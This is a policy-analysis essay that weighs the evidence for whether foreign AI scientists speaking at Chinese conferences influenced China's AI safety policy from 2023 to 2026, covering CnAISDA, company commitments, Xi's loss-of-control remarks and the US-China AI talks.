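Chinese leaders now talk about the dangers of advanced AI far more openly than they did when Altman and Hinton addressed the BAAI conference in June 2023. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told WAIC that loss of control must be prevented. Foreign guests had been urging something like this at Chinese conferences for three years, but there is little evidence that they brought about the change. In the best-documented case, a foreign guest prompted Chinese experts to publicly support an idea that some of them probably already held. Most of the other changes have better explanations than the foreign speeches.

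### Three tests of influence

If a speech changed policy, the change should come after the speech and resemble what that speaker said more closely than what many other people were saying. Ideally, someone in China who took part in the decision would give the speaker some credit.

A speech can't have influenced a policy that came before it, but the fact that a policy came after a speech doesn't show influence. BAAI now meets every June and WAIC every July, so any new Chinese policy comes less than a year after some foreign speech. The last of these conferences before Xi's speech was the 2026 BAAI meeting, where the best-known foreign guests discussed cryptography and learning by trial and error.

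Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the speaker's phrase is unusual. Many governments want "early warning" of AI risks, but a party document that compared AI to a tiger cub would point to Hinton. An official crediting a speaker would be the strongest evidence, but it is also the least likely to appear, because Chinese officials gain little by admitting that a foreigner changed the party's mind. No official is known to have credited a conference guest with any of the changes below, but this is only slight evidence against the guests' influence.

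| Change | Latest BAAI or WAIC meeting before it | What its wording most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety commitments, December 2024 | WAIC, July 2024 | Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul |
| Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes, February 2025 | WAIC, July 2024 | The British and American institutes |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | WAIC, July 2024 | The Chinese counterpart's launch document |
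| Zheng Nanning's warning, July 2025 | BAAI, June 2025 | General debate about self-improving AI |
| Revised company commitments, July 2025 | BAAI, June 2025 | The 2024 commitments |
| Xi's WAIC speech, July 2026 | BAAI, June 2026 | The Politburo session of April 2025 |

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The case for influence is strongest for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that its leaders present as China's version of an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, reports that for seven months there was no sign China would follow. Then, on a panel at the BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese experts responded to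 comments by Max Tegmark with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute. CnAISDA debuted publicly in February 2025, at an event beside the AI summit in Paris.

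Tegmark therefore passes the timing test and perhaps part of the wording test, since the panellists were responding to him. But the panel doesn't show that he gave them the idea. That same month, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", which he had probably been planning for some time. A plenum decision presumably takes longer than a few weeks to draft. Singer and colleagues attribute CnAISDA mainly to the example of the foreign institutes and to a small group of well-connected Chinese experts who wanted to work with them.

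These experts' gains were modest. CnAISDA links Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several other bodies, but in mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own and did not test models. Its website was only in English, and its English name put "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reversed them. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely to take part in international discussions. If Tegmark helped at all, he helped China gain a body to represent it abroad, not one that sets binding rules for Chinese labs.

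### Promises from companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and support research on the safety of the most advanced systems.

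The model for this was a diplomatic summit in Seoul in May 2024, where AI companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks stating which levels of risk would make them act. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. None of the Chinese signatories has published such a framework, according to The Cognitive Revolution, whose host spent two weeks in China in July 2026. His best guess is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping if they published their own.

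CnAISDA released a revised version of the domestic commitments at WAIC in July 2025. Five more companies had joined by then, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, bringing the total to 22. Concordia AI found the first five promises unchanged. The sixth, previously about research, now covered assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk settings and preventing risks in "frontier fields", though it didn't define those risks. It no longer mentioned AI agents or robots. A new seventh promise committed companies to take part in global dialogues on AI safety.

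Hinton and Bengio both took part in the session where CnAISDA released this text, but the companies must have agreed to it beforehand. The revision also moved away from Hinton's main subject, which was what agents might do by themselves. It no longer mentioned agents, and the abuse it covered is something people do with AI systems. Only the seventh promise, which a company can keep by attending a conference, sounds like something a foreign guest would request.

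### The Politburo's study session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning gave the lecture and Xi spoke at the end. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), this was the first time the Chinese government had described AI as bringing "unprecedented risks and challenges". Xi called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, which was more specific than earlier high-level documents. The readout didn't mention artificial general intelligence or even generative AI.

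Chinese leaders do not usually encounter new ideas at study sessions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that party staff choose an expert and work on the lecture with him until it fits the leader's priorities. One professor said his lecture took more than three months to prepare, and lecturers may go through up to three dress rehearsals. The thinking behind Xi's remarks was therefore probably in place by early 2025.

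ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor says the new safety language most closely matches a document that CnAISDA circulated in Paris that February, which proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The contributor credits the thinking of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and notes that Xue had lectured at three study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019. Xue's specialty may be a simpler explanation for the phrase "emergency response" than anything a foreigner said about AI.

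Hinton arrived in Shanghai three months after the session, so his visit can't explain it. His 2023 video might have reached the Politburo indirectly, for example through Yao, who knows him and many other Western scientists, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Zheng's warning and the first safety plenary

Zheng spoke about AI in WAIC's main forum on 26 July 2025. Most of his talk was about systems that understand goals, make plans and deal with other AI agents, and he devoted one slide to safety and governance. He based his warning about AI that runs its own training on the claim that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself.

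This is largely a problem of time. People need to test each system before it helps to build the next one. If a thorough test takes three months and a new version appears every month, the testers fall further behind with each version, and their results cover systems that have already been replaced.

Zheng had not spoken publicly about this kind of risk before, but ChinaTalk found that he had given more general warnings, calling AI a double-edged sword and pointing out that technology had caused disasters in the past. In July 2025 he added the specific danger of self-improvement. Hinton spoke in the same forum, but Zheng had presumably prepared his slide by then, and the two made different arguments. Hinton's was about the subgoals of AI agents, while Zheng's was about the speed of development.

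WAIC also held its first plenary session on safety that day. CnAISDA organised the three-hour event, where Huo Fupeng, an official from the state planning commission, became the first official to confirm publicly that the association had government support. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the government advisory body CAICT, warned that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since CAICT helps set standards, his opinion may matter more in practice than a visiting laureate's.

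The Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and David Patterson were on the programme. Their names may have helped the organisers secure a plenary, although nobody has reported this. Concordia AI counted 16 safety forums, only one more than in 2024, but safety had moved to a more prominent stage.

### Xi's speech in 2026

A year later, on 17 July 2026, Xi told WAIC that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes this official English wording in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, calls the remark Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. He had used the term that January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

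Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks. Kristy Loke, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, thinks this overlaps with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group observes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks, often in the same phrase as other subjects, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place.

Some Western readers suspect that "loss of control" here means the party's loss of control over society. The Cognitive Revolution's host thinks this is only part of the meaning. Xi introduced the speech by asking how people should live with machines that think, which suggests that his concern went beyond censorship.

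Xi's wording doesn't suggest a foreign guest's influence. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in the same order as in April 2025. China's science ministry had already included the idea of permanent human control in a set of ethical norms in 2021. In July 2023 the Chinese ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

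Zhang spoke five weeks after Hinton's video address to BAAI, so the address could have influenced him. But Xi and Zhang want the kind of control that Hinton thinks people will lose. Hinton's remedy is to train AI so that it doesn't want to take over, and none of the specialists in DigiChina's forum reports any trace of that idea in Xi's speech.

### Graylin and Triolo disagree

Two visitors to the 2026 conference had different impressions of how far Chinese thinking had moved. One of them, Alvin Graylin, found little concern in the leading Chinese labs about losing control of AI. He reports that they generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already consider burdensome. The labs define artificial general intelligence as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", which sounds more like a capable employee than a threat.

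An earlier report, from April 2025, supports him. In it, Alibaba and a state standards institute described in detail how Alibaba trains, attacks and filters its models to make them safer. Concordia AI found that the methods were similar to those of Western companies but mostly served to meet Chinese regulations. The Alibaba report didn't discuss catastrophic risks.

Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development, including how they use tools. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has built a set of tests that extends to catastrophic and even existential risks, and Tsinghua is working on international standards for evaluation. Triolo sees a division of labour, with institutions in Shanghai building many of the testing systems and those in Beijing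 working out which risks to test for.

Graylin and Triolo can both be right, because Graylin was mainly describing companies and Triolo was mainly describing research institutes, where Graylin also saw growing attention to loss of control. The institutes could do more work on loss of control without any developer changing its plans. Triolo was also measuring change over a year, while Graylin was describing the situation in July 2026.

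Graylin and Triolo seem to disagree about how the government understands safety. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood it as information control, while Triolo thinks Xi's speech suggests that the official meaning of *anquan* is starting to widen. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the authorities to require more testing of models before release. Tests of whether a model resists being shut down would support Triolo's view, while tests only for banned content would support Graylin's.

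The foreign scientists at the conferences spoke mostly to researchers, so any effect should appear first in the institutes that impressed Triolo. An effect there might not change the models that Chinese companies release.

### Chinese sceptics

Jack Ma told Musk in 2019 that AI was no threat to humanity, but few prominent people in China have rejected the danger so flatly since. More often they distrust the motives of the countries that warn about it. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the party's main theoretical journal that advanced nations were maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up in AI. He did not say that safety warnings were part of this effort, and he also wanted China to assess the risks more thoroughly. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, came closer to saying so in September 2026, when he dismissed the American debate about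 slowing AI down as "fear-mongering".

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, accepts much of the argument. In the article that introduced CnAISDA to English-speaking readers, she urged the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks. However, she disagreed with Bengio, who has warned against releasing increasingly powerful models for anyone to download. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness also makes problems easier to find. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so her argument suited China's interests, although plenty of Western researchers would agree with it.

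Her response suggests that a Chinese expert may agree with a foreign speaker that the danger is real and still reject proposals that would hold back Chinese companies. Requests for more testing or for shared accident reports would probably meet less resistance than requests to slow down or to stop releasing models.

### Rival explanations

Chinese scientists had reached many of the same conclusions independently of the foreign speakers. Singer and colleagues report that some had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. At WAIC in 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated", which is blunter than most foreign speakers have been in Shanghai. Xi had praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, so the party could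 hardly dismiss him as a crank or a foreign mouthpiece.

Foreigners have influenced Chinese AI safety research, and Chinese researchers say so openly. In July 2026 Tsinghua launched an AI safety hub, and the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch. The slides showed the logos of Western groups whose work the Chinese researchers were building on, such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Speakers named similar hubs in Berkeley and London as examples to follow. Chinese output on AI safety had by then grown from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month. The researchers at the launch were crediting papers and organisations, which they could have followed without any keynotes in Beijing or Shanghai.

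One Chinese policy scholar, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, has invoked a conference guest by name. In a presentation to Alibaba in April 2025, Lu said that China and the United States share concerns about alignment, as voiced by scientists like Hinton and Yao. This was almost two years after Hinton's video address and three months before his visit, and Lu could have learned of Hinton's views from the press. Still, the remark supports one hope of those who favour such speeches, which is that a famous foreigner's name can help a Chinese expert make the case at home.

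Another explanation for the change among leaders, from Xiaomeng Lu, is that Chinese models caught up. When they lagged, the government could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant and regulate only how people used AI. That became harder as the models approached the frontier. The dates fit well, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Politburo studied AI in April, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before Xi's speech. But this doesn't explain why a Chinese ambassador was talking about stop buttons in 2023, when Chinese models were well behind.

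Diplomatic ambition helps explain Zhang's remarks, since he was addressing the Security Council. Lu thinks China also needs to engage with other countries' worries about AI if it wants to lead, especially where it hopes people will adopt its models. This would account for CnAISDA's English website and its launch in Paris. It explains less about the Politburo session, where Xi was instructing his own officials and spent much of his time on chips, data and industry.

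The three explanations are largely compatible. Chinese scientists probably supplied most of the ideas, the progress of Chinese models gave leaders a reason to listen, and the desire for international influence shaped the institutions those leaders set up. Foreign speakers may have strengthened the scientists' position a little, but the broad course of Chinese policy would probably have been much the same without their speeches.

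### The official talks of 2026

Separately, the American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. No second round of talks took place after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

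Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He added that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. This shared interest in keeping AI away from criminals and terrorists differs from Hinton's fear that people will lose control of AI.

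Bessent proposed the alert channel for serious AI incidents at the trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI in the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI at the time.

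During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's English text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" just as a new name for AI, so the American text doesn't imply that the talks are about machines more intelligent than people.

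Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover the alert channel and the sharing of AI testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a formal round of the dialogue there. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again on 16 November. Three days later, Trump said he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

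The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it could still allow a person to approve a target in two seconds because a computer recommended it. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

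Neither government nor any of these press reports connects the talks with the conferences in Beijing and Shanghai. Triolo comes closest, but he was making a forecast and did not suggest that the conference had caused anything. After WAIC in 2026, he wrote that the two countries would need common methods for evaluating models, and that some of this work would begin when they met in September. Bessent did put testing methods on the agenda for November.

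The alert channel also resembles ideas that experts had discussed in Shanghai, including at the closed workshop on AI emergencies in 2025. Graylin describes a session in 2026 where the proposals included common categories for AI incidents, a standard way to report them and thresholds for deciding which ones mattered. But it was Bessent who proposed the alert system to the Chinese, so if the conferences contributed to it, the idea most likely reached officials in Washington through Western participants.
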